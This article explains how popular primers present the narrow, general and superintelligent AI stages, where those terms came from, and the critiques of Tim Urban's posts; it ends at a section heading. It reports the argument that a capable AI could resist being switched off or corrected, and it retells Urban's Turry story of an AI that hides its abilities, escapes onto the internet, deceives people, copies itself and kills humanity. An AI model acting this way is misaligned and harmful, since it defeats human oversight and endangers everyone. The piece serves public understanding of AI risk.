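# Explaining superintelligence to the public: the three-stage model, the analogies, and their effect on concern about AI

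## Narrow, general and superintelligent AI: the terms and where they came from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. Academic writers have discussed the idea under various names since the 1960s. People outside the field often learn about it from primers, which are texts or videos for a non-technical audience. Primers often divide AI into three stages. *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence?*, an explainer on the technology news site SlashGear, describes three types of AI. It places everything in use today, "from chatbots to self-driving cars", in the first type and describes superintelligence as still several steps away. *From ANI to AGI and ASI*, a post on a website of the publisher Springer Nature, presents the same three types as "major stages".

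Narrow AI (ANI, for artificial narrow intelligence) performs one task or a small set of related tasks. The stock example is a chess program. Urban (2015), in *The artificial intelligence revolution*, a popular post on his blog Wait But Why, describes one that can beat the world champion and can do nothing else. In a later talk, which Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported, he used the music service Pandora, which can recommend a song but has no dating advice to give. (The chatbots on SlashGear's list fit the definition badly: a single chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and plan a trip.)

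General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly the full range of mental work a human can, though definitions differ. There is no agreed example, so primers describe an imaginary one. Urban, for instance, describes a machine "that can perform any intellectual task that a human being can".

Explanations of the third stage, artificial superintelligence (ASI), use comparisons instead of examples. Urban asked his Wharton audience to imagine explaining to a chimpanzee how people build a skyscraper, to illustrate that a superintelligent machine's work might be just as far beyond human understanding. Readers therefore have to accept this stage largely on the basis of an analogy, whereas they can check the first stage against things that exist.

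### Where the words came from

The three terms come from separate debates spread over some forty years, and the people who introduced them were mostly trying to answer different questions.

Superintelligence is the oldest of the three ideas. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now refers to the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off ever faster improvement.

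Good was only partly the early voice of warning that primers usually present. He opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and much of what follows is a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory, which he thought the machine's designers would need. He also saw a problem of control, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Quotations of the passage sometimes omit that condition, as in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026). Good's definition has a single threshold, the cleverest human being, and no stages below it.

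John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in the philosophy of mind in 1980. Many primers now offer them as other names for AGI and ANI. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind, and he named the claim in order to attack it. The encyclopedia entry *Weak AI* quotes him as saying that weak AI "would be useful for testing hypotheses about minds, but would not actually be minds". His distinction doesn't depend on performance, so a program that outdid every human at every task would still be weak AI if it understood nothing.

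The same entry lists four meanings that later writers have given "strong AI": general intelligence, human-level intelligence, superintelligence and machine consciousness. The term can therefore refer to the second or third stage of the popular three-stage model, or to machine consciousness, which is not part of that model.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, but few people noticed it. Gubrud was worried about arms races. He argued that if self-replicating molecular machines or advanced AI could fully automate military production, two roughly equal powers would each feel pressure to start building up weapons first. Generality mattered to him because a general system could replace human brains at jobs as different as running a factory and planning a battle.

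The term "artificial general intelligence" entered AI research separately, as a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years after choosing the title.

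The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that Searle had already given the phrase another meaning, and that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly insulting label for a system like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. He also had doubts about his own term. No real intelligence is totally general, he wrote; every system will solve some kinds of problem better than others, and some systems are merely more general than others. The primers turned this matter of degree into a stage that a machine either has or has not reached.

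Kurzweil had avoided the insult by pairing "strong AI" with "narrow AI". In his 2005 book, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, narrow AI performs "a useful and specific function" that once required human intelligence, and does so at human level or better. "Narrow" therefore refers only to a system's range. Kurzweil also expected narrow AI to become "less narrow" gradually as engineers combined methods, which leaves no obvious point where one kind of AI ends and the next begins.

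The modern definition of superintelligence comes from a forecast by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which a futures-studies journal published the following year, Bostrom (1997) estimated the processing power of the human brain and asked when computers would match it. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Both can do things no individual can, but Bostrom did not count either as an intellect, and he pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

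His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a simpler definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, of an intellect far above "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It omits the comparison with the best human brains and the list of skills. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) had already noted in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that "superintelligence" had become more common than Good's term.

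It is harder to document how these terms became one sequence, but the idea of a sequence came before the abbreviations. In passages quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, Bostrom's 2014 book describes AI as far below a human baseline, then level with it, then level with the combined intellect of humanity, then far past that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this way of thinking the linear model because it ranks all intelligent beings on a single scale.

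It is unclear who first put ANI, AGI and ASI in a sequence. Urban's post of 22 January 2015 is an early dated use, but there is no evidence that it was the first. He credits Bostrom with the definition of ASI and nobody with the three-part scheme. He gives "Weak AI" as another name for ANI and "Strong AI" as another name for AGI, so terms from Searle's dispute about minds become labels for two levels of performance. For ASI, he quotes Bostrom's older definition, which says "much smarter", then widens it to include anything from a computer slightly smarter than a human to one trillions of times smarter. He also describes the scheme as a road from ANI through AGI to ASI, a sequence that Good's argument did not need.

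### The argument the stages lead up to

Primers use the three-stage model to introduce the claim that superintelligent AI could be dangerous. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, AI researchers mean by intelligence something close to the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. This definition leaves open what the goals are. If a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, more intelligence would help it make more paperclips, but would not make it honest, modest or open to moral persuasion. Getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend is called alignment. Muehlhauser and Helm think alignment is hard because human values are complex and nobody knows how to specify them exactly. The makers of an ordinary program can switch it off and fix a mistake in its goals. A system far more capable than its makers might prevent the repair, because a repaired machine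 would no longer achieve its current goal. An intelligence explosion would also leave people little time between the last system they could correct and the first they could not. The outcome could then be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. It also does not depend entirely on fast improvement, since slow improvement would give people more time to find a mistake but would not by itself make the goals right.

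### Analogy, metaphor and frame

Nobody can show readers a superintelligent machine, so writers explain it in distinct ways by relating it to other things.

An analogy carries relations over from a familiar case, the source, to an unfamiliar one, the target. Physics teachers compare an electric circuit to water in pipes: voltage corresponds to pressure and current to flow. The comparison misleads a pupil who expects electricity to pour out of a cut wire, so a good analogy should indicate where it stops applying. Muehlhauser and Helm compare an advanced AI to an unstoppably powerful genie who will enforce, to the letter and for ever, whatever moral principles people give it. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the same pleasant experience. Muehlhauser and Helm then name the two features that are meant to carry over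 to a machine, the genie's enormous power and its literal reading of instructions. Naming them helps a reader who doubts that an advanced AI would be so literal see which part of the comparison to dispute.

A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another, often without spelling out the comparison. People talk about "spending" an afternoon or "wasting" an hour as though time were money, and hardly notice. "Intelligence explosion" is also a metaphor. Good's reasoning was about machines that design better machines, and the word "explosion" adds a suggestion of violence.

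A frame is a choice of words or emphasis that brings out some aspects of an issue over others. For example, a butcher can truthfully label the same minced beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". Names can be frames too. In September 2026 the US president began using "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term.

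A frame does not necessarily change anyone's mind. A framing effect is the difference in people's answers caused by a difference in frame, and researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to different frames. Suppose a clinic tells a random half of its patients that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, and tells the other half that 10 in 100 die. If 80% of the first group and 65% of the second agree to surgery, the framing effect is 15 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who pick up an alarming book about AI may already have been alarmed, so comparing them with everyone else could overstate the book's effect.

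### Understanding, concern and policy support

A primer can change a reader's understanding, concern or policy support. Understanding means grasping what the claim says, such as that a chess program counts as narrow even though it beats every human, or that the argument about danger does not depend on a robot turning evil. Concern is how worried a person is, or how likely they think serious harm is. Surveys often ask about these separately, and a person can think a disaster is unlikely and still worry about it a lot. Policy support is whether the person would back a particular measure, such as a licence for the largest AI systems or a ban on building superintelligence.

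People can understand the argument about superintelligence, worry about AI, or support regulating it without doing the other two. A computer scientist may be able to recite the argument and think it is wrong. Someone whose idea of AI comes from *The Terminator* may be badly frightened but misunderstand the argument. Another person may share the fear but oppose a licensing law because they distrust the agency that would run it. Someone who has never heard of superintelligence may support the same law to protect jobs.

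Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological research in which laypeople associate intelligence with good traits, such as being careful and correct, and dissociate it from dishonesty. They suspected that readers would therefore assume a more intelligent AI would also be nicer, so their chapter uses "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence". If they are right, the usual term both misleads readers and makes them less concerned about AI. However, the research they cite is about how people see intelligence in other people, and they did not test whether their substitute made readers more worried or better informed.

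## How popular primers tell the story

Muehlhauser and Helm dropped the word "superintelligence" because they feared that readers would picture a kind machine. Tim Urban kept the word and wrote a horror story to cure readers of the same habit. The story comes in the second of two long posts, both from January 2015, which take a reader who thinks of AI as science fiction through the whole case for worrying about it. By May of that year Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, was calling them probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book of the previous decade. (He agreed with them in general and corrected a long list of details.)

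The first post is about how superintelligence could arrive and how fast, and the second is about what would happen to people afterwards. ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命* reprints the first post in English beside a Japanese translation.

### Accelerating progress

Urban begins by imagining that someone uses a time machine to bring a man from 1750 to 2015 and shows him motorways, video calls and recorded music. Urban thinks the shock might kill him. If the man went home and did the same with somebody from 1500, that person would be amazed by many things but would survive, because the world changed much less between 1500 and 1750. For a shock as great as his own, he would have to fetch someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming. A person from 12,000 BC would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to someone who had never come across fire or language. Urban calls each of these intervals a "Die Progress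 Unit", and they get shorter towards the present.

Urban takes the explanation from Kurzweil, whose "Law of Accelerating Returns" holds that advanced societies progress faster because they already have better knowledge and tools. Kurzweil estimates that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken only 20 years at the pace of the year 2000. By his estimate, the same amount of progress then took 14 years, and he expected the next to take seven. At this rate, the twenty-first century will see 1,000 times the progress of the twentieth. These figures require a unit of progress, and the only one Urban gives is the amount that would make a time traveller die of shock.

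All this encourages readers to doubt their own skepticism. Urban attributes people's dismissal of such forecasts to three mistakes: they extend the past in a straight line, judge from too short a period, and trust personal experience. In explaining the second, he says that progress follows S-curves, which start slowly, rise quickly and then level off. He concedes that technology had been "less groundbreaking" since 2008, but treats this as a lull before the next curve. He mentions only in the second post that each further step in intelligence might be harder than the last, and so cancel out the acceleration, and he gives the doubters just a sentence or two.

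### The road from narrow to general AI

Urban introduces ANI, AGI and ASI only at this point, as three "calibers" of AI. He puts all the AI that existed in 2015 in the first, including anti-lock brakes, spam filters, Google Translate and the programs that set airline ticket prices. He writes that a narrow system can at worst cause an isolated disaster, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs briefly wiped $1 trillion off the stock market. He attributes a threat to human existence only to the third caliber.

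Urban connects the first caliber, narrow AI, to the second, general AI, mostly through metaphor. In one, each new narrow system lays a brick on the road to AGI and ASI. He also borrows a comparison of today's systems to the amino acids of the early Earth, lifeless material that one day "woke up". Both images suggest that general AI will emerge once enough narrow AI accumulates, a strong claim about how the technology works that he doesn't argue for.

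Urban does explain why AGI is hard to build. He says calculus is easy for computers and seeing is difficult because sight evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while calculus had no such history. In 2015, telling a dog from a cat was "spectacularly difficult" for a machine, and so was understanding a paragraph in a six-year-old's picture book. At Wharton he added recognizing the letter B in a fancy font, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These examples are now the most dated part of the posts. Ordinary chatbots can do all of these tasks, yet an IBM explainer updated in July 2026 still calls AGI "a hypothetical stage". A reader who took Urban's list as a description of the gap between the first two calibers would have expected AGI by now.

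Urban then asks what it would take to close the gap, starting with hardware. ChatGPT Lab's reprint has the figures. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at about 10 quadrillion calculations per second by scaling up estimates for single regions by weight, a method Urban admits is "a little iffy". One Chinese supercomputer already exceeded that in 2015, but it cost $390 million and used 24 megawatts of power, while the brain uses 20 watts. Kurzweil's preferred measure was how much computing $1,000 would buy. In 2015 it bought about 10 trillion calculations per second, a thousandth of a brain, up from a millionth in 2005 and a billionth in 1995. Urban therefore expected an affordable computer with the power of a brain by 2025.

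Urban's forecast doesn't match the rule he uses to explain it. He cites Moore's law, which he says doubles computing power about every two years. That makes five doublings in a decade, or a factor of 32. His forecast needs a factor of 1,000, which takes ten doublings, one every year. Under the rule as he states it, $1,000 would have bought about a thirtieth of a brain's computing power in 2025. Few readers will have done this calculation, and they would have remembered the date.

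Hardware would not make a machine intelligent without the right software, and Urban admits that "no one really knows how to make it smart". He describes three strategies. The first is to copy the brain. Engineers could do this loosely, with artificial neural networks that strengthen the connections behind a right answer and weaken those behind a wrong one, or exactly, by slicing a brain, scanning the slices and running the result as a program. At the time, researchers had managed this exact copying for a worm with 302 neurons, while a human brain has about 100 billion. The second strategy is to imitate evolution by setting a group of programs a task, merging the best performers, deleting the rest, and repeating this for many generations. The third is to build a computer whose main skills are AI research and rewriting its own code. Urban thinks this last strategy might be the most promising,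 and the rest of his story depends on it. He writes that "at some point, one of them will work", and his only reasons are the general speed of progress and the fact that evolution produced a brain.

### The staircase and the jump

Urban gives two separate arguments that, after reaching the human level, a machine would not stay there for long, but he does not distinguish between them.

One of Urban's arguments is that the gap in intelligence between the dullest person and Einstein looks enormous to people but is tiny compared with the whole range of animal minds. An AI that improved at a steady pace would therefore seem for years to be a slowly improving animal, then reach the level of what Bostrom calls "the village idiot" and pass Einstein shortly afterwards. This would surprise people even though progress had not sped up, because the human levels are so close together on the scale.

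Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out the same argument on its own, with a ladder from a mouse to a chimpanzee to an average Joe to Einstein. According to the argument, if AI reached the mouse's level in 2020 and the chimpanzee's in 2030, it would not necessarily reach Joe's in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050, because it might go from Joe's to Einstein's in a single day. The blogger had already used the idea in his own primer, *Superintelligence FAQ*, with the board game Go as evidence. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. By 2017 he was describing his belief in the past tense, writing that he had found the argument really convincing when he first heard it and had thought the data supported it.

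Urban's other argument is Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine at the village idiot's level makes the first leap and each later leap comes faster. This argument does require a speed-up, and it depends on the assumption that extra intelligence speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty of the problem slows it down.

Urban then gives an example of how it "could happen", shortly after telling readers that everything he was about to describe was "real science and real forecasts". After decades of work, a computer understands the world about as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour it produces the theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics. Ninety minutes after that it is an ASI, "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Readers may well remember the 170,000, but it and the hour are illustrations that look like results. The reasoning about leaps contains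 no quantities from which anyone could calculate either figure.

In the second Wait But Why (2015) post, Urban draws the scale as a staircase, with animals on the lower steps and people further up. A machine two steps above people would be as far beyond them as people are beyond chimpanzees, a comparison he also used at Wharton. He stresses that the difference is one of kind, since speeding up a chimpanzee's brain a thousandfold would not enable it to assemble a model from a kit, even with ten years to practise. A machine near the top of the drawing would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and the superintelligence he has in mind is far above the top.

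The staircase also illustrates the claim about speed. A machine might take years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, but only hours per step once it is two steps above humans. By the tenth step above them, it might be climbing four steps every second. He says in a note that the animals' positions are not based on numerical data and give "just a general ballpark". The picture therefore explains the claim but is not evidence for it. Readers can easily miss the note, and the evenly spaced steps look much like a measurement.

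### What the experts had answered

Urban's second Wait But Why post does cite evidence about timing. In a 2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences when machines would match humans. The median expert put the chance at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Urban also cites a poll that the author James Barrat took at Goertzel's annual AGI conference, where 42% of respondents expected AGI by 2030 and only 2% thought it would never come. He calls the two results "pretty similar". But people who attend an AGI conference are unlikely to think AGI is impossible, so the 2% is weak evidence of what the wider field believes.

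Müller and Bostrom also asked how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. The median expert put the chance at 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years. Urban guessed from these two answers that the chance would reach 50% at about 20 years, and estimated that the median expert would expect superintelligence by 2060.

This fits badly with the rest of the posts. The median expert in his own source thought even a two-year transition unlikely, but in his best-written scenes it takes hours or weeks. In his defence, Bostrom and many other thinkers in the field did expect a fast transition. But a reader who remembers the scenes and forgets the table will come away believing a minority forecast and thinking that the experts share it.

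The same survey asked whether AGI would be good for humanity. On average, the experts gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one. Urban reports both numbers and mainly concludes that the experts expect a large change, since they gave a neutral outcome only 17%.

### The handwriting machine

In the second post, Urban insists that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do and that anyone who claims to know has misunderstood the word, but he then tells a detailed story about what one does.

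Wait But Why presents a story before explaining it. A 15-person start-up called Robotica builds Turry, a machine with an arm that handwrites notes, to sell to firms that send advertising by post. Turry practises the sentence "We love our customers", compares each attempt with a library of samples and adjusts its methods. Its single goal is to write and test as many notes as it can and to keep improving. One day it requests a library of casual English. The quickest way to provide this is to connect Turry to the internet, which the company's rules forbid for any self-learning system. Because rival firms are close behind and Turry is well below the human level, the engineers decide that one hour online can't do any harm. A month later they start coughing and die, as does everyone else on Earth. Within a year, neat stacks of notes cover the planet.

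Urban afterwards goes through the plot again from the machine's side, with a set of terms that come largely from Bostrom:

| What the engineers see | What was going on | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Turry gets better at handwriting, and better at getting better | It rewrites its own methods until it is far beyond human intelligence | Takeoff |
| It goes on behaving like a simple, friendly machine | Signs of superintelligence would lead people to take precautions | Covert preparation |
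| It requests casual English and gets an hour online | It had predicted the engineers' discussion. Once connected, it hacks into servers, tricks people into delivering DNA to laboratories and stores copies of itself elsewhere | Escape |
| A month later everyone dies | Tiny robots spread over the whole planet release poison gas at the same moment | Strike |
| (Nobody is left to see) | It turns the planet's material into notes, solar panels and copies of itself | Overt operation |

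Urban teaches the point cleverly by telling the story twice. In the first telling, the deaths look like a machine turning on its makers, the film plot Urban wants readers to give up. The second shows that Turry's goal never changed, and that it still aims to write notes however intelligent it becomes. Removing the people who might switch it off is what Urban calls an instrumental goal, a means to that end. So is getting more material, and human bodies are made of usable atoms. Urban compares this to people cutting their hair to look attractive, when they have nothing against the hair.

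The story makes it very clear that the argument doesn't require an evil robot, but it also includes many details that the argument doesn't need. A reader who doubts that microscopic robots could cover the Earth in a month, or that a robotic arm for writing advertising could become superintelligent unnoticed, may reject the whole argument because of those details. Elsewhere in the post, Urban retells the old "gray goo" worry, in which self-replicating robots eat all life. Eric Drexler, who coined the phrase, wrote to him after publication that the idea "belongs with the zombies". Urban added the email to the post but kept Turry's self-replicating robots in the story.

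Urban also uses anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits to a machine, even though he calls the habit behind it a mistake and makes avoiding it one of the themes of his post. To counter the habit, he asks readers to imagine a spider far more intelligent than any human, which would still be a spider and would have no more sympathy for them than before. But he calls his AI character Turry "she" throughout, and writes that she plays dumb, plays nice and "really wanted" to be good at writing her note. It is hard to see how he could have told a gripping story otherwise, since a story needs a character.

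After the Turry story, Urban turns to remedies and rules most of them out. A superintelligence told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains, and one told to keep them safe might lock them in their homes. He says unplugging it would fail, just as a spider would fail to starve a human by withholding its web, because the human can pick an apple. That comparison answers the objection only for readers who already accept that the gap in intelligence would be so wide. The best proposal he found is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: give the machine the goal of doing what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Urban is not thrilled to stake humanity on a sentence like that, but he thinks enough clever people with enough time might manage to build a friendly superintelligence.

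### Sparrows, marbles and a bomb

Much of the second post is a popular version of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the year before, which Urban recommends as the most rigorous book on the dangers. The book opens with Bostrom's best-known fable, about the sparrows and the owl. Wait But Why covers it in one sentence. Some sparrows decide to adopt a baby owl so that it will help and protect them when it grows up. A few others warn that this may not be a good idea, but the rest are excited by the plan and ignore them.

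The fable and the Turry story involve different mistakes. Robotica's engineers don't intend to build anything powerful, and they go wrong in one careless hour. The sparrows want a powerful creature for sensible reasons, and they have a warning in good time. The fable doesn't depend on speed, self-improvement or a secret plot, and an owl that took years to grow would be just as dangerous. The fable better fits an argument about companies that openly try to build superintelligence, but it explains less, because everyone already knows that owls eat small birds, while the Turry story has to show why a harmless machine would kill.

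Urban takes two more images from Bostrom. The first illustrates risk over many inventions. Humanity draws marbles from an urn, one for each invention. Most are white and do good or no harm, some are red and do damage, and there may be a black one that ends the species. Nobody has drawn a black marble yet, but nobody would be alive to report it if they had. Bostrom thinks superintelligence is the most likely black marble. The second image, meant to alarm, shows people as small children playing with a bomb. They can hear it ticking faintly if they hold it to their ears.

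### What Urban asks of his readers

The second post is more balanced than a summary of its Turry story suggests. Its central picture is a beam on which every species balances until it falls. Every species that has fallen so far has gone extinct, but Bostrom thinks a species could also fall on the other side and become immortal, and that superintelligence would probably knock humanity off one way or the other. Wait But Why devotes a long section to the good side, following Kurzweil's predictions. He expected AGI by 2029 and, by 2045, a transformed world in which machines in the bloodstream repair the body and nobody has to age. Urban guesses that for every expert who believes Kurzweil, three think he is far off. Urban was surprised that most of the critics still accepted that these things were possible if people could reach superintelligence safely.

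He sorts the experts into neighbourhoods on a map, with "Confident Corner" for those who expect the good outcome and "Anxious Avenue" for those who find both outcomes plausible. He says one aim of the posts is to move readers from the camp that prefers to think about other things into any of the expert camps, even the one that is totally uncertain.

His closing appeal is correspondingly mild. He writes that nothing matters more than getting this right and that people should take their time and be very careful, and he adds, "let's talk about it". He also says there is more money in building AI than in making it safe, and that companies and governments are racing each other. He proposes no law, treaty or agency, and doesn't ask anyone to sign or fund anything. Of the three things a primer can change, he tries to change understanding and concern but not policy.

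Urban's two posts don't make it obvious which policy readers should favour. He calls for as much caution as it takes, but then says that he thinks about not dying, and that it would be a shame if someone cured death just after he died. He says he changed his mind back and forth for a month. A reader who accepts everything in both posts could worry about extinction and still want AI development to go faster.

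### How far the scheme has travelled

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many people read the posts. Y Combinator (2018), the start-up investor, introduced Urban on its podcast as the author of posts "read millions of times", but that also covers his writing on Elon Musk and the search for alien life. There is better evidence of who recommended the AI posts. *Wait But Why*, a short notice that Guan (2015) wrote in June 2015 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, called the humorous blog's posts "a perfect primer for the layperson". The Japanese version came years later, and its editors at ChatGPT Lab used ChatGPT to help translate it. By then the posts were partly out of date, since they list recognising what is in a photograph among the things computers fail at.

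The three stages have spread more widely than the argument Urban attached to them. *The evolution of artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the Swiss bank UBS, lists ANI, AGI and ASI as the "three phases of AI" and invites readers to "time-travel to the future". In a promotional tone, it describes AI as being on a "journey" that people will both fear and celebrate, and advises readers to be prepared. Urban called the same sequence a road that humanity "may or may not survive". Both texts present the stages in the same order, so the order alone can't explain why Urban's version is frightening.

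The three-stage model makes the later stages look scheduled. The word "phase", like "stage" in IBM's explainer, implies that another will follow, and Urban's image of a road implies a destination, even to readers who skip his reasons for thinking anyone will reach it.

By 2022 the scheme was apparently a routine way to open a talk. In TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022), which cites Urban for the three categories, the writer complains of having sat through "too many corporate and government presentations" that began by trying to explain them. One person's experience can't show how common this was, but it suggests the scheme had reached managers and officials who had come to hear about software they might buy or regulate. The writer thought the three abbreviations made it harder for them to understand one another, and advised technical leaders to avoid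 "false continuums".

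## What the three-stage model loses and what it is good for

Muehlhauser's reply to Urban goes through the two posts almost line by line. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted people to take superintelligence seriously, and he ended the reply with a job advertisement for mathematicians. His corrections are therefore mostly about what Urban lost by simplifying.

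### An ally's corrections

Urban got some facts wrong. He wrote that researchers had just emulated a flatworm's brain, and that an ant and then a mouse might follow. Muehlhauser answered, "No we haven't." The mistake matters because Urban used the worm as evidence that emulating a human brain mostly required continuing the same work. Muehlhauser thought the obstacle would probably be brain scanning and neuroscience, which were likely to lag far behind computing power. He also checked Urban's evidence that Kurzweil's predictions usually come true. The article Urban linked to gave a success rate of 86%, but Kurzweil had graded his own predictions, and independent graders found a much lower rate.

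Other statements were exaggerations. In Urban's metaphor, every new narrow system adds a brick to the road to AGI. Muehlhauser thought most of them would probably add nothing, because AI methods have often worked well at first, then reached a dead end and been replaced. He also noted that expecting AGI to lead very quickly to superintelligence was a minority view even in Urban's own source. And he thought that Urban, in describing a 90-minute leap, ignored how much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, where even a fast-thinking machine has to wait for the results of experiments.

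Urban also understated how pessimistic the people on his "Anxious Avenue" often were. Many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

The remaining slips were conceptual. Urban wrote that Turry started as a Friendly AI and "turned Unfriendly". Muehlhauser explained that, in the usual sense of those words, an AI that does harm once it is powerful was Unfriendly all along and had been too weak to do it before. Urban says much the same later in the post. MIRI had begun to drop the term "Friendly AI" because it made people think of C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*. Urban also claimed that most current models for reaching AGI relied on self-improvement. Muehlhauser expected human engineers to do most of the work up to AGI, and self-improvement to take over only after that.

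### What has happened to the corrections

Muehlhauser's reply is now more than eleven years old, and parts of it have dated as badly as the posts.

He wrote that almost nobody in AI was working on the kind of recursive self-improvement an intelligence explosion would need, because it was too far beyond what systems could do. Companies now publish figures on how much their models contribute to building the next ones. Economists have begun to model the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes signs over the past year of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

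Muehlhauser also wrote that most AI systems were not goal-directed. His example was Siri, which as far as he could tell followed a long list of rules about how to respond to different requests. That may still be true of most software that people call AI, but it is a poor description of the leading systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists jobs that AI systems have recently done from start to finish, including translating a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system and drafting repairs for them. Nobody could write a rule for every situation that comes up in work like this, which is the reason Muehlhauser gave for thinking that more autonomous systems would need goals. These examples don't settle whether a system that finishes an assigned job has a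 lasting goal, as Turry did.

### One scale or several

The three-stage model ranks all machines on a single line, so it cannot represent a machine that is brilliant at one thing and useless at another. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues use two dimensions instead in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. They call their 2023 placings of AI systems approximate.

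| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert: at least the top 10% | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| Exceptional: at least the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
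| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this would be ASI |

Deep Blue was far better at chess than ChatGPT was at most things, but ChatGPT could do far more, so neither was simply ahead of the other. The three-stage model puts both in its first stage. A narrow system can also become superhuman at its task without becoming more general.

Even this grid leaves out detail, because a general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent AGI" could therefore be superhuman at some tasks and weak at a few.

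The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to the word "intelligence" itself. In *When Machines Improve Machines* and a longer essay published with it, he argues that writers slide between two meanings. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, show that machines are gaining cognitive skill, and conclude that machines are gaining the ability to achieve goals in general. He asks what would change if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. People might improve both more quickly, but most engines and generators already run at 15% to 40% of the physical maximum, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

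The complaint about a single scale holds for all of today's leading systems, which are ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. But a single scale works for comparing a superintelligence with a human. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use a measure from two of their co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. An agent's score is its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simple tasks, so any two agents can be ranked. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and an average hides differences between abilities. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.1 at memory ties with one that scores 0.5 at both. But a system that beats people at virtually everything comes out ahead of them under any weighting.

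This doesn't answer Vinding's point about power stations. Genewein and colleagues accept a version of it, writing that even a system far more intelligent than humans would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

### No single moment of reaching human level

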